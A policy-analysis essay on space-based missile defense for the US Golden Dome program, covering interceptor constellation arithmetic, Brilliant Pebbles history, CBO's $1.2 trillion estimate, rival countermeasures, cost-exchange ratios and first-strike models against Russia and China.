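An interceptor that has only a few minutes to reach a missile must orbit low, at 300 to 500 kilometers. At that height it moves at nearly eight kilometers a second and can't stay over one place. If it can fly 280 kilometers in the time available, it can protect against a given launch site only while it is within 280 kilometers of the site, which lasts little more than a minute on each pass. A circle of that radius around the site covers about 246,000 square kilometers. If the interceptors are spread over the band between 43 degrees north and 43 degrees south, which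 covers about 348 million square kilometers, only about one in 1,400 is inside the circle at any moment. The absentee ratio, the number of interceptors that must be in orbit for one to be in reach of a launch, is therefore about 1,400.

Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, used this reasoning to estimate how many interceptors the United States would need against particular missile forces. Their model comes from a 1990 article by two supporters of space-based defense, the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller. It reduces to one formula:

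N = 4 × S × sin L × (R / (v × t + r))²

N is the number of interceptors in orbit, S the number of missiles launched together, L the highest latitude the satellites defend, R the earth's radius (6,378 kilometers), v the interceptor's speed, t the time it has to fly, and r the radius of the launch area. The fraction compares the size of the earth with the distance an interceptor can cover, and squaring it gives a ratio of areas. The flight time t is the missile's burn time minus the delay while the defender detects the launch, judges it a threat and sends an order. The table assumes a speed of four kilometers a second and a delay of 30 seconds.

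| Launch area | Missiles launched together | Time for the interceptor to fly | Distance it covers | Interceptors in orbit per missile | Total in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One North Korean base, with hypothetical fast-burning missiles | 4 | 70 s | 280 km | 1,411 | 5,646 |
| Hami silo field, China | 110 | 160 s | 640 km | 248 | 27,319 |
| Dombarovsky silo field, Russia, with Sarmat missiles | 34 | 315 s | 1,260 km | 78 | 2,646 |

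Defending against the Sarmat field takes the fewest interceptors, even though it holds more than eight times as many missiles as the North Korean base. Lair and colleagues assume that the Sarmat, a large liquid-fueled missile, burns for 245 seconds, like its predecessor. They also give the interceptor another 100 seconds after the engines stop, while the missile's upper section is releasing its warheads. An interceptor can therefore fly four and a half times as far as in the North Korean case. Because the number of interceptors required per missile falls with the square of that distance, each Sarmat requires about one-eighteenth as many.

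That low number would let many warheads through, because an interceptor that arrives near the end of the 100 seconds hits a missile that has already released most of its warheads. If interceptors had to arrive before the engines stopped, the formula would give about 5,500 instead of 2,646.

The North Korean case is the opposite extreme. Lair and colleagues chose a 100-second burn to show how much burn time matters, and North Korea may not currently be able to build a missile that burns out that quickly. Its liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 burned for 289 seconds, and the formula gives only about 410 interceptors against four of them, a modest constellation by current standards.

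The delay matters nearly as much as the burn time. Against the fast-burning missiles, cutting the delay from 30 seconds to 15 lowers the requirement from 5,646 to 3,830, and extending it to 45 raises the requirement to 9,141. Lair and colleagues point out that a 15-second delay would leave practically no time for a person to decide, and that such a system might attack a peaceful space launch.

The formula leaves out several things that would raise these numbers. It allows one interceptor per missile, so a second shot at each would double the constellation. It assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly. If they accelerated steadily for 40 seconds, each would lose 80 kilometers of range, and the North Korean case would need about 11,000 interceptors instead of 5,646. The Chinese figure covers only Hami, one of three large silo fields. A second field, Yumen, is roughly 400 kilometers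 away, so many of the same interceptors would be needed against both fields if they fired at the same time.

The formula ignores that satellites bunch together near the northern and southern edges of the band they cover, which gives launch sites there more than the average protection. But a more detailed estimate suggests that the formula is too optimistic overall. According to an Arms Control Association comparison of earlier studies, the American Physical Society panel estimated that it would take 1,600 interceptors to stop one solid-fueled North Korean missile with a 170-second burn, and roughly 16,000 to stop a salvo. The formula gives about 350 for the single missile. Its results are best treated as rough minimums.

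### BAMBI and Brilliant Pebbles

The US Air Force set up the first space-based interceptor program, Ballistic Missile Boost Intercept (BAMBI), in 1961 to compete with the Army's ground-based interceptors. The Strategic Defense Initiative revived the idea in the 1980s, and its best-known design was Brilliant Pebbles. Earlier plans had relied on separate satellites to detect launches and to carry weapons, but each Pebble would carry its own sensors. It would sit inside a "life jacket", a small satellite that supplied power and protection until the Pebble fired. The Heritage Foundation, which supported the idea, described thousands of rockets no more than 40 inches long.

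The Pentagon planned 4,600 Pebbles for the first phase of its missile shield. In 1991 congressional auditors put the cost of the Pebbles and their life jackets at $2.5 billion, or $6.4 billion with management, facilities and other expenses. The higher total comes to about $1.4 million per Pebble, or $3.4 million in 2026 dollars.

The program's supporters usually assumed interceptors that flew at six kilometers a second. According to Lair and colleagues, the technology available when Boeing began work in 1987 would have reached only about one kilometer a second, and a failed 1992 flight test was meant to evaluate an interceptor that could reach two. If the launch area is small, cutting interceptor speed from six kilometers a second to two requires nine times as many interceptors in orbit.

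The government canceled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993. Baucom, a Missile Defense Agency historian, attributes this to opposition in Congress and a lack of interest in the Clinton administration, and argues that the technology remained available. NASA and the Pentagon reused much of it in Clementine, a probe that orbited the moon. But Clementine weighed 424 kilograms with its fuel, while advocates had expected a Pebble to weigh about 45 kilograms without its life jacket. Some of the difference was the fuel Clementine needed to reach the moon. Politics may have ended the program, but the program had not shown that it could build the interceptor assumed in its cost estimates.

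### The dispute over fast-burning missiles

Canavan and Teller argued in a 1990 *Nature* article that Brilliant Pebbles could defend against the Soviet Union's heaviest missiles at an acceptable price. They proposed a trial constellation of 100 Pebbles for $1 billion. Their calculation allowed about 600 seconds between the launch of a Voevoda, which NATO called the SS-18, and the release of its last warhead.

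Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, replied a few months later in "Brilliant Pebbles Won't Do". He argued that the Soviet Union could replace its slow missiles with solid-fueled ones that carried a single warhead and burned for only 100 seconds, with a weight increase of about 5 percent. He estimated that one existing Soviet missile, the mobile Topol, burned for 180 seconds.

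Later evidence supports Garwin on the facts he could check. Russia's published data for a space rocket based on the Topol show a burn time of 186 seconds. Lair and colleagues worked out from another converted missile that the SS-18's engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. The rest of the 600 seconds was for releasing warheads, and an interceptor that arrived five seconds before the end would have been too late to stop nine of the ten. In 2011 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, treated 100 seconds after burnout as the longest delay that could still be useful, and said that even this was often too late.

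The next table applies the formula to the 34 Dombarovsky silos, with a 30-second delay and interceptors flying at six kilometers a second, the speed Canavan and Teller assumed. Only the time allowed for interception varies.

| Time from launch to the last useful interception | Interceptors needed for 34 missiles |
|---|---|
| 600 s, as Canavan and Teller assumed | 380 |
| 345 s, the SS-18's burn plus 100 s | 1,210 |
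| 245 s, the SS-18's burn alone | 2,530 |
| 186 s, the Topol's burn | 4,670 |
| 100 s, Garwin's proposed missile | 20,400 |

Canavan and Teller could still argue that the Soviet Union would have had to replace its best missiles, which carried ten warheads each, with Garwin's, which would carry one. Moscow would then have needed ten times as many missiles to deploy the same number of warheads. Forcing a rival into that expense would have been an achievement, but it would not have provided near-perfect damage limitation, because each additional missile launched from the same area would have required more interceptors in orbit.

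### The weight of a fast interceptor

Doubling the interceptors' speed would cut the constellation to about a quarter of its size. But a rocket has to accelerate its own fuel, so each increase in speed takes disproportionately more fuel. In 2026 the physicist David Wright calculated how an interceptor's speed affects the weight of its satellite. He assumed a kill vehicle that weighs 30 kilograms empty and 95 with its fuel and tanks, a booster rocket, and a life jacket weighing 40 percent as much as the interceptor it protects. Lair and colleagues applied his method to three speeds. The last two columns are for the four fast-burning North Korean missiles, with a 30-second delay.

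| Interceptor speed | Weight of each satellite | Satellites needed | Total weight in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km/s | 715 kg | 5,646 | 4,000 tonnes |
| 6 km/s | 1,835 kg | 2,510 | 4,600 tonnes |
| 8 km/s | 5,420 kg | 1,413 | 7,700 tonnes |

The faster constellations have fewer satellites but weigh more in total. In 2025 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton proposed Brilliant Swarms, a system of 2,000 interceptors weighing 40 to 80 kilograms each, for about $25 billion. Wright concluded that such light interceptors would not work. *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem*, defensehub's summary of his paper, puts the cost of a workable version at $85 billion to $105 billion over 20 years.

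Lair and colleagues deliberately assumed a very low price for each interceptor, $1.3 million, and used the commercial price of a Falcon 9 launch. At those prices, the constellation for the Hami field would initially cost $118 billion. Satellites in such low orbits fall out of orbit after about five years, so replacing them would cost another $24 billion a year. They also write that a doubled constellation against Sarmat would cost about $4 billion, but their table lists $11.4 billion for a single constellation.

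At $500 a kilogram, the launch price CBO expects from the next generation of heavy rockets, the Hami constellation would cost about $45 billion, which the United States could afford. The main question would then be the price of the interceptor, and $1.3 million looks far too low. The Navy pays $27 million to $30 million for an SM-3 Block IIA, and the kill vehicle on the homeland interceptors cost about $60 million in today's money. The Pentagon bought both in small numbers, so mass production should lower prices, but nobody yet knows how far.

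### The $1.2 trillion estimate

On May 12, 2026, CBO published an estimate that a national missile defense meeting the goals of President Trump's executive order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon had not released a design, so CBO based the estimate on a design of its own.

TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's reasoning. CBO assumed that the system should engage ten long-range missiles launched almost together, with two shots at each, so 20 interceptors had to be in reach at any time. That would take 7,800 in orbit, or 390 for each one in reach. For an absentee ratio of 390 and nearly global coverage, the formula gives an interceptor range of about 650 kilometers, which takes about 160 seconds to cover at four kilometers a second.

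CBO put the average cost at $22 million per satellite. Keeping 7,800 in orbit would require launching nearly 1,600 replacements a year, and roughly 30,000 satellites over 20 years. This layer accounts for $743 billion of the system's total cost. Launches make up less than 5 percent of the layer's cost, so even eliminating launch costs would save little. Without the orbital interceptors, the system would cost $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026).

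General Guetlein, who puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion, rejected CBO's estimate, saying it took old technology designed to defend small areas and multiplied it across the country. "They're not estimating what we're building," he said, as reported in Breaking Defense's *CBO’s $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate based on bad data* (2026). He argued that the physics of orbital interception is sound and that the remaining problems are economics and scale. He acknowledged that he had never done it "end-to-end" or proved that it was affordable, and he told Congress that boost-phase interceptors would not go into production if they cost too much.

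David Mosher, who leads CBO's work on national security, replied that his office had priced the executive order because Congress asked it to, and that no outsider knows what the program is building. The program had refused repeated requests for a briefing, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026). Guetlein has cited foreign intelligence threats as a reason for releasing so little information. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*, Mosher accepts that new technology could make some space-based parts cheaper over time, though probably not soon.

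The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems, so both could be right. CBO suggests that the Pentagon is planning something smaller, expects other parts of the defense budget to pay for some of it, or both. The ten-missile figure is more useful for judging near-perfect damage limitation. A single Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles. Mosher says his office sized the system for a fairly large North Korean attack or a modest one from Russia or China. CBO also says that Russia or China could overwhelm it with the forces they have today.

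Even ten missiles would be difficult to stop. Nobody has ever intercepted a missile from orbit, so the chance that an interceptor would destroy its target is unknown. If each interceptor had the 55 percent chance used earlier for ground-based ones, two shots would stop a given missile about 80 percent of the time, and the chance of stopping all ten would be about 10 percent. If each interceptor worked 80 percent of the time, the chance of stopping all ten would rise to 66 percent.

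Larger attacks would require proportionally more interceptors. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* estimates that an attack of 50 to 100 missiles would require thousands or tens of thousands of interceptors. At CBO's ratio of 780 satellites per missile, 100 missiles launched from one region would require 78,000 satellites. SpaceX's Starlink network, the largest in orbit, has about 10,500.

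### Golden Dome's contracts and deadlines

In April 2026 the Space Force announced 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion in total, to develop prototype interceptors. Breaking Defense's *Space Force tasks a dozen companies for Golden Dome space-based interceptors* (2026) reports that the interceptors are supposed to work in the boost and midcourse phases and against gliding weapons, and that the Space Force expected them to be ready to demonstrate in as little as two years. MeriTalk's *Space Force Taps 12 Companies for Golden Dome Space-Based Interceptor* names SpaceX, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon and Anduril among the winners.

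The companies compete through four stages, which the program calls gates. They first design an interceptor and test its components, then build a version that can go into space, show that it works there, and show that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. By August 2026 the first gate had closed, and Guetlein said every company was "progressing exceptionally well", according to Aerospace America's *Guetlein*.

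On November 30, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had dropped several companies for falling short at that first gate. According to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*, SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems lost their places in the contest to write the software that would control the satellites. Booz Allen Hamilton, which had proposed Brilliant Swarms, and Firefly Aerospace left the group working on how to fire an interceptor from a spacecraft. SpaceX was still competing to build the hardware, and Anduril, Lockheed Martin and True Anomaly also remained, according to Mint's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX out of key Golden Dome contest*. The gates are meant to eliminate companies, so the cuts are weak evidence about whether the technology will work, but they do show that the contest had got no further than component tests by the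 end of 2026.

El Cronista reports that the program's first stage, Epic 1, is due in 2028 and should deter a limited attack by a smaller state or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. It will rely largely on equipment the Pentagon already owns. Epic 2, due in 2035, would add technology that isn't ready, such as directed-energy weapons and new sensors. Guetlein has promised that the system he delivers in the summer of 2028 will be operational and will protect the whole country. CBO expects orbital interceptors to take several years to develop, so the 2028 system will probably have few, if any.

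The program's stated goals are also narrower than the executive order's. At an April hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a speaker said that Golden Dome would complement the nuclear deterrent and defend against accidental, unauthorized, rogue, decapitation and coercive attacks. These do not include a full retaliatory strike by Russia or China.

### Getting missiles past the constellation

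In the 1980s, Soviet scientists advising their government proposed an "asymmetric response", which meant making missiles harder to intercept and attacking the satellites instead of building a matching shield. Chinese officials later said they would do much the same.

Shortening the burn is the most effective way to make missiles harder to intercept. A report to an early Strategic Defense Initiative panel reportedly found that a solid-fueled missile could burn out in 60 seconds if it carried up to 20 percent less payload. An interceptor launched 30 seconds after the missile and flying at four kilometers a second would cover only 120 kilometers before burnout, so one orbiting 300 kilometers up could not reach the missile even from directly overhead. Russia reportedly designed the Topol-M, the Topol's successor, with a faster burn to complicate missile defense. If China filled the Hami field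 with missiles that burn out in 100 seconds, the number of interceptors needed there would rise from 27,319 to about 130,000.

Each warhead on a missile can also have its own small rocket stage, so that the warheads separate as soon as the main engines stop. An interceptor arriving after that would destroy at most one warhead. Russia tested this in 2017, and some analysts believe China's new DF-61 uses it. On Sarmat, it would remove most of the extra 100 seconds that keep the number of interceptors needed low.

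A rival could also use up the interceptors by launching cheap missiles with no warheads alongside the real ones. In peacetime, it could fire research rockets whose exhaust looks like a missile's, in the hope that an automated system would attack them. It could also launch its silo-based missiles first, then fire mobile missiles from farther along the satellites' path once the nearest interceptors had been used. Lair and colleagues note that a careful choice of orbits could counter this last tactic.

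The satellites are vulnerable because they follow predictable paths at low altitude. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where much of the Brilliant Pebbles work was done, found that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Pebbles at about one-fortieth of their cost. Russia and China have tested anti-satellite missiles, though these missiles probably cost far more than the weapons in the study. Both countries have also built lasers that can dazzle satellite sensors, and in 2019 Russia's defense minister said that at least five of its mobile missile divisions had such lasers. North Korea announced in February 2026 that it would develop "special assets" for attacking satellites.

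The absentee ratio makes such attacks easier. A rival facing CBO's constellation of 7,800 satellites would only have to destroy or blind the 20 or so within reach of its launch site, then fire before others replaced them a few minutes later. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable far more satellites, including many unrelated to missile defense. US officials have said that Russia is working on a weapon of this kind.

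However, a state trying to escape retaliation would attack the rival's anti-satellite launchers, lasers and command posts along with its missiles. The rival's surviving crews might have no contact with one another and be unable to coordinate an attack on satellites with a missile launch a few minutes later. Anti-satellite weapons would be more useful if the rival used them before the strike, during a crisis or while the constellation was still incomplete. Fast burns and separate stages for each warhead are built into the missile and need no coordination, so they would work even if only one crew and one launcher survived.

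## Allowing for the other side's response

A calculation based on a rival's current arsenal assumes that the rival does nothing while the other state builds its system. Nobody can hide thousands of orbiting interceptors, and Golden Dome's second stage isn't due until 2035, so Russia and China have years to prepare. Moric objects that plans to destroy a rival's last missiles presume the rival would "passively observe" the undertaking.

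Even a modest response by the rival can undo much of the attacker's damage limitation. In the 1,000-warhead case, an average of 11 warheads arrived. Suppose the rival builds no new warheads but keeps more of its mobile launchers on the move, so the attacker destroys 60 percent of the warheads they carry instead of 80 percent. The rival also adds decoys, which cut the first defensive layer's success rate from 50 percent to 20 percent. The average number of warheads that arrive rises to 24.

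### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender must spend to offset each additional dollar the attacker spends. The defender can outbuild the attacker when the ratio is below one, but when it is above one, the attacker can keep pace for less than the defender spends.

Moric estimates that a Russian or Chinese intercontinental missile costs about $42 million, including its silo and upkeep, and that a ship-based American interceptor costs about $60 million, including its share of the ship's radar and launcher. If the missile carries five warheads and no decoys, and each interceptor works 90 percent of the time, stopping 90 percent of the warheads takes five interceptors. These cost $300 million, about seven times as much as the missile.

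With two convincing decoys per warhead, the defender faces 15 objects. If its interceptors work half the time, close to the test record of the ground-based ones, firing two at each object and then two more at each one that survives takes an average of 37.5 interceptors, which cost $2.25 billion. The ratio is 54 to one. Moric's own model, which also includes Next Generation Interceptors at about $487 million each, gives eight to one in the easy case and 70 to one in the harder one. It leaves out the defender's sensors and development costs, so the true ratios would be worse for the defender.

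Moric's defense lets a tenth of the warheads through, and a stricter standard costs more. If a leader wants a 90 percent chance that no warhead arrives, each added warhead also raises the success rate needed against all the others. If interceptors work 90 percent of the time, there are no decoys, and the defender can't check whether one shot hit before firing the next, it needs 300 interceptors against 100 warheads but about 706 against 200. The extra 406 interceptors cost about $24 billion, 29 times as much as the $840 million for the 20 missiles that carry the extra warheads.

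Orbital interceptors do no better. At the prices Lair and colleagues used, the constellation against China's Hami field would cost just over $1 billion for each of the field's 110 missiles, about 25 times Moric's price for a missile. With the cheaper launches CBO expects, the ratio would fall to about ten. The rival would do best to add missiles to its existing field, because other satellites would be overhead at a distant one and the defender could counter missiles there at no extra cost.

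The ratio applies to a first strike too, because every cheap, empty silo can cost the attacker two warheads.

A defender may be able to afford a bad ratio if it is much richer than its opponent. The American economy is hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, and Moric accepts that the United States might be able to afford the disadvantage in that case. But it could not afford even eight to one for long against China, whose economy is more than half the size of America's. Some advocates expect advanced AI to reverse the ratio by making the defender's hardware far cheaper.

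### Nitze's three tests

Paul Nitze, President Reagan's senior arms control adviser, made the ratio a condition for deploying missile defenses. In a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, he said that a defense had to be effective, able to survive an attack, and cheaper at the margin than the offense it was meant to stop. If the new technologies could not meet these standards, he said, "we are not about to deploy them" (Arms Control Wonk, *Nitze's Strategic Concept*, 2010).

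The State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) argued that a defense that could not survive attack would give the other side an incentive to strike it first in a crisis, and that a defense costing less than the missiles it stopped would discourage the other side from building more missiles.

Some supporters of Reagan's program thought Nitze was trying to sabotage it. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, quotes Daniel Graham, a retired general who lobbied for missile defense, saying that the tests "were put in to kill" the program. William Burns, a general who had served on one of Nitze's negotiating teams, replied that they were meant to stop the early deployment of a defense nobody knew would work. The tests make sense whichever general was right about the motive, but they apply mainly to defenses against a large, deliberate attack, because a small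 defense against an accidental launch doesn't have to win a spending race.

On the public evidence, Golden Dome's orbital layer does not yet meet any of the three. Nobody has intercepted a missile from orbit, and the cost-exchange ratio favors the attacker by a wide margin. The satellites' predictable orbits leave them exposed to attack, and the Atlantic Council points out that CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate excludes the cost of defending them.

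### Weapons that avoid ballistic-missile defense

Instead of overwhelming the defenses, a rival can use weapons that they were not built to stop.

| Weapon | How it avoids ballistic-missile defense | Where it is still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile | Flies low through the atmosphere | To fighters and air-defense missiles, and on its bomber, ship or submarine before launch |
| Hypersonic glider | Leaves its rocket early and maneuvers below the midcourse interceptors | While the rocket is boosting, and near the target |
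| Fractional orbital bombardment | Puts a warhead into low orbit and brakes it before a full circuit, so it can arrive from any direction | While the rocket is boosting |
| Burevestnik | Uses a nuclear engine to fly long detours around radars | Before launch, and to fighters that can find it |
| Poseidon | Travels underwater to a coastal city | Aboard the submarine that carries it |
| Bomber | Flies through the atmosphere, and can fire cruise missiles from far away | On the runway, and to fighters |

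Cruise missiles are the most familiar of these, and the main difficulty is detecting them in time. Because of the earth's curve, a radar on a 30-meter mast can detect a missile flying at 50 meters only within about 50 kilometers. At 800 kilometers an hour, that leaves about four minutes. A radar on an aircraft nine kilometers up can detect the same missile more than 400 kilometers away, which leaves about half an hour. But the aircraft have to be in the air all the time.

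CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* found that existing technology could shoot cruise missiles down. But the cheapest systems it examined for covering the contiguous United States would cost roughly $75 billion to $180 billion over 20 years, and Alaska, Hawaii and the territories would cost extra. Operators would have very little time to distinguish hostile missiles from the many civilian aircraft in American airspace. A rival could also overwhelm the defenses of any one place by sending many missiles there. CBO questioned whether the money would be well spent when a rival could more easily attack with ballistic missiles. That objection would no longer apply if ballistic-missile defenses worked, so a state seeking near-perfect damage limitation would have to pay for both kinds of defense.

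Ballistic missiles can also take unusual routes. On a depressed trajectory, a missile flies lower than normal and spends less time in space, which leaves less time to intercept it. Lair and colleagues note that this shortens the missile's range and subjects it to more heat and stress, but suits submarines that can fire from close to their targets. The Soviet Union deployed a fractional orbital system from 1969 until the early 1980s. US officials said that in 2021 China tested a glider that flew most of the way around the world before descending.

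Most of what outsiders know about Burevestnik and Poseidon, two of Russia's new weapons, comes from the Russian government. Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say* reports that Russia's top general told President Putin that Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometers in about 15 hours on October 21, 2025. That is about 930 kilometers an hour, the speed of an airliner. Russia released no footage of the flight. *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile* cites US and other Western estimates that only two of at least 13 tests by 2019 had partly succeeded. An explosion that the United States linked to the program killed seven people in 2019.

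In May 2026 Putin said that work on the Poseidon and Burevestnik weapons was in its "final stage," according to *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, from the Russian state news agency TASS. He had announced a successful Poseidon test the previous October. In August 2026 both aircraft that Russia uses to track missile tests arrived at an Arctic airfield. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) cites their arrival as a sign that another Burevestnik flight was coming.

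An attacker could probably destroy most of these weapons before launch while Russia has only a few at known bases. A leader who would accept no arriving warheads would still have to account for each one, even if it would land most of a day after the war began. That leader would also have to consider a bomb smuggled in by boat or truck.

### How Russia and China have reacted

Russia's Defense Ministry says it began developing Burevestnik after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Although governments often blame their weapons on rivals, the missile's design supports this claim. A country with hundreds of ballistic missiles has little use for a slow, hazardous cruise missile unless it fears that defenses will someday stop the ballistic ones.

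The withdrawal did not lead Russia to build a larger arsenal, though. Its deployed long-range warheads declined for years after 2002, under treaties signed that year and in 2010. Missile defense seems to have influenced the kinds of weapons Russia developed more than the number it deployed. The 2010 treaty expired in February 2026, so Russia may now load more warheads onto the missiles it already has. That would be one of its quickest ways to respond, although many of its roughly 2,600 stored warheads are for shorter-range weapons.

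New missiles take much longer. Sarmat, the heavy missile that could fly over the South Pole, has had only two confirmed successful tests, the latest on May 12, 2026. UNN's *Russia may have secretly tested the "Sarmat" nuclear missile* reports that analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies suspect a third because of activity around silos in Siberia, but that satellite images show no direct evidence of a launch. Russia still planned to put Sarmat on duty by the end of the year.

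In May 2025 China and Russia jointly condemned Golden Dome as deeply destabilizing. Lair and colleagues report that Chinese officials planned to copy the Soviet asymmetric response and called this the "Andropov solution," after the Soviet leader of the time.

The role of missile defense in China's buildup is much less clear. China's stockpile was in the low 200s in 2020 and its large silo fields appeared in 2021, so an American program announced in 2025 cannot have started the expansion. The interceptors in Alaska had been in place for more than 15 years by 2021, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

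The kinds of weapons China is buying are a better clue to its motives. More silos and faster warning protect against a first strike, because they give the attacker more targets and less time. Gliders, fractional orbits and a separate rocket stage for each warhead help against missile defense. Additional warheads help against both. China appears to have pursued all of these, so missile defense is probably one cause among several, though the public evidence isn't enough to determine how much it contributed. China also has reasons unrelated to American interceptors, including a possible war over Taiwan and Xi Jinping's wish for armed forces that rank with the world's strongest, so it might have built many of the same weapons even if the United States had never deployed an interceptor.

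### Why a threatened state may fire sooner

Building missiles takes years, but a state can raise its alert level in days. Suppose it has 100 silo missiles with one warhead each, and an attacker could destroy 95 of them on the ground and intercept 90 percent of any that were launched. If the state waits out the attack, its five surviving missiles have a 41 percent chance of landing at least one warhead. If it launches all 100 on warning, an average of ten warheads arrive. Without the attacker's missile defenses, the five survivors would probably be enough to deter an attack, so the state could wait instead of launching on warning.

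Leaders who fear such an attack could make it harder by adopting launch on warning, letting commanders fire without further orders, keeping mobile launchers on the road with warheads aboard, or sending more submarines to sea. Dispersal alone would raise the number of warheads needed against China's long-range mobile launchers from dozens to one or two thousand. A state that openly pursues damage limitation may therefore lose its best opportunity, a surprise attack on a rival at low alert.

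If a country's defenses lead the other side to plan on firing within minutes, that country also becomes more exposed to an accident. A false alarm is far more dangerous under such a plan, and the first warheads could land on the defended country. In a paper written in late 1984, Nitze already worried that both sides had incentives "to act quickly and decisively" in a crisis, which made rapid escalation more likely.

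Among the other side's possible responses, Lair and colleagues consider faster-burning missiles and additional warheads mostly harmless to stability. They worry more about lasers that blind satellites, plans to destroy satellites early in a crisis, and nuclear weapons in orbit. These responses would target a defense that fails Nitze's survival test. He warned in 1985, Time reported, that such vulnerable defenses would be "tempting targets."

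### The case for defenses despite the response

Even imperfect defenses make an attack harder to plan. A rival that wanted to fire two or three missiles as a warning could not be sure any would arrive, and firing 50 to make sure would risk a much larger war. Moric, a critic of Golden Dome, accepts that a defense could strengthen deterrence in this way if the rival's forces did not change.

Defenses also make the rival's weapons more expensive. If faster-burning missiles carry 20 percent less, a missile that held five warheads now holds four, and a state that wants to keep 1,000 warheads on its missiles needs 250 missiles instead of 200. At Moric's price, the extra 50 cost $2.1 billion. Money spent on longer routes, decoys or nuclear-powered torpedoes can't be spent on tanks or ships. American strategists have made a similar argument for bombers, because bombers led the Soviet Union to spend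 heavily on air defense. But forcing a rival to spend an extra dollar is a poor bargain if it costs the defender eight, and some of the rival's money goes into weapons that the defenses can't stop.

Supporters of missile defense also reject the assumption that rivals would show restraint if the United States did. The State Department argued in 1985 that the Soviet Union had kept expanding its offensive forces after the 1972 treaty limited missile defenses. Officials running Golden Dome describe it as an answer to maneuvering weapons that Russia and China are already building. Each side therefore presents its own program as a response to the other's. The Soviet record is good evidence that limiting defenses doesn't guarantee restraint, but it doesn't show that a large defense would have no effect on what rivals build.

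The end of the Cold War is harder to interpret. According to the U.S. State Department, Soviet negotiators were arguing in February 1985 that they would need to build more intercontinental missiles if Reagan's missile defense program went ahead. Instead, the Soviet Union signed treaties in 1987 and 1991 that reduced both sides' nuclear forces. In his Arms Control Wonk essay, Michael Krepon credits Nitze with using the program to obtain deep cuts, while Moric calls it an obstacle to arms control that encouraged a Soviet buildup. The United States never deployed the system, so neither account shows how Moscow would have responded to one that worked.

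## Putting the steps together for Russia, China and North Korea

Few public studies follow a first strike through to the weapons that survive it. The best known, Lieber and Press's *The End of MAD?* (2006), is about Russia. It argued that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, the ability to destroy a rival's long-range nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

### Russia and the 2006 model

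Lieber and Press modeled a surprise American attack that used 2,890 warheads against 799 targets. They concluded that it would probably destroy every Russian long-range launcher. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a commentary from a website that tracks Russian forces, pointed out that they meant literally every one. Lieber and Press reported in *Foreign Affairs* that the attack still succeeded if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than expected, if only 70 percent of them worked, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder.

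Even with a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each target, the United States would have only a 45 percent chance of destroying all 799. But the result depends far more on Russia's alert level than on the number of targets. Lieber and Press assumed that Russia's submarines were in port, its mobile missiles in garrison and its bombers on a few runways, and that its leaders could not launch anything before the first warheads landed. They wrote that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal would still probably fail.

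Three scholars replied in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007). James Wirtz argued that the assumptions about alert and warning determined the result of the calculation. A president might be able to catch Russia unprepared in calm times but would have no reason to attack. A crisis might provide a reason, but Russia would probably have sent out submarines and mobile launchers by then. Wirtz also pointed out that Russia would still have hundreds of short-range nuclear weapons, which it could use against American bases and allies.

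Lieber and Press answered that Russia might soon be unable to save its forces by raising their alert level, because its submarines rarely patrolled and American tracking was improving. According to Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, commentators in Russia quickly dismissed the whole argument, attacking its logic and method and calling it irresponsible.

Lieber and Press expected the balance to keep shifting toward the United States, and in some ways it did. With the new fuze, an attacker would need fewer submarine warheads to destroy the silos. But the United States now has only 1,770 deployed warheads, about 1,100 fewer than the modeled attack used. Russia has also replaced many of its Soviet-era missiles and submarines and launched new warning satellites.

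A small lapse in the attack would now spoil it. Suppose the United States destroyed everything except one Borei-class submarine with 64 warheads and one regiment of nine mobile launchers with four warheads each. Russia would have 100 warheads left, as many as in the earlier example of an unauthorized submarine launch, and about 76 would again get past the 44 American interceptors, even if Russia used no decoys.

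### China in 2016 and today

Glaser and Fetter (2016) asked whether the United States should try to keep its ability to limit damage from a Chinese attack. They counted only about 45 Chinese missiles that could reach American cities, 20 in silos and 25 on mobile launchers.

They set their threshold for significant damage limitation as a range. The lower end was ten warheads on ten cities, which they thought could do far more harm than the immediate destruction because the economy and government might collapse. Ten 200-kiloton warheads on the centers of the ten largest cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of American output. The upper end was 40 equivalent megatons, or roughly 100 warheads of 250 kilotons, enough to kill about 20 percent of Americans. Equivalent megatons adjust for yield because several small warheads devastate more area than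 one large warhead of the same total yield.

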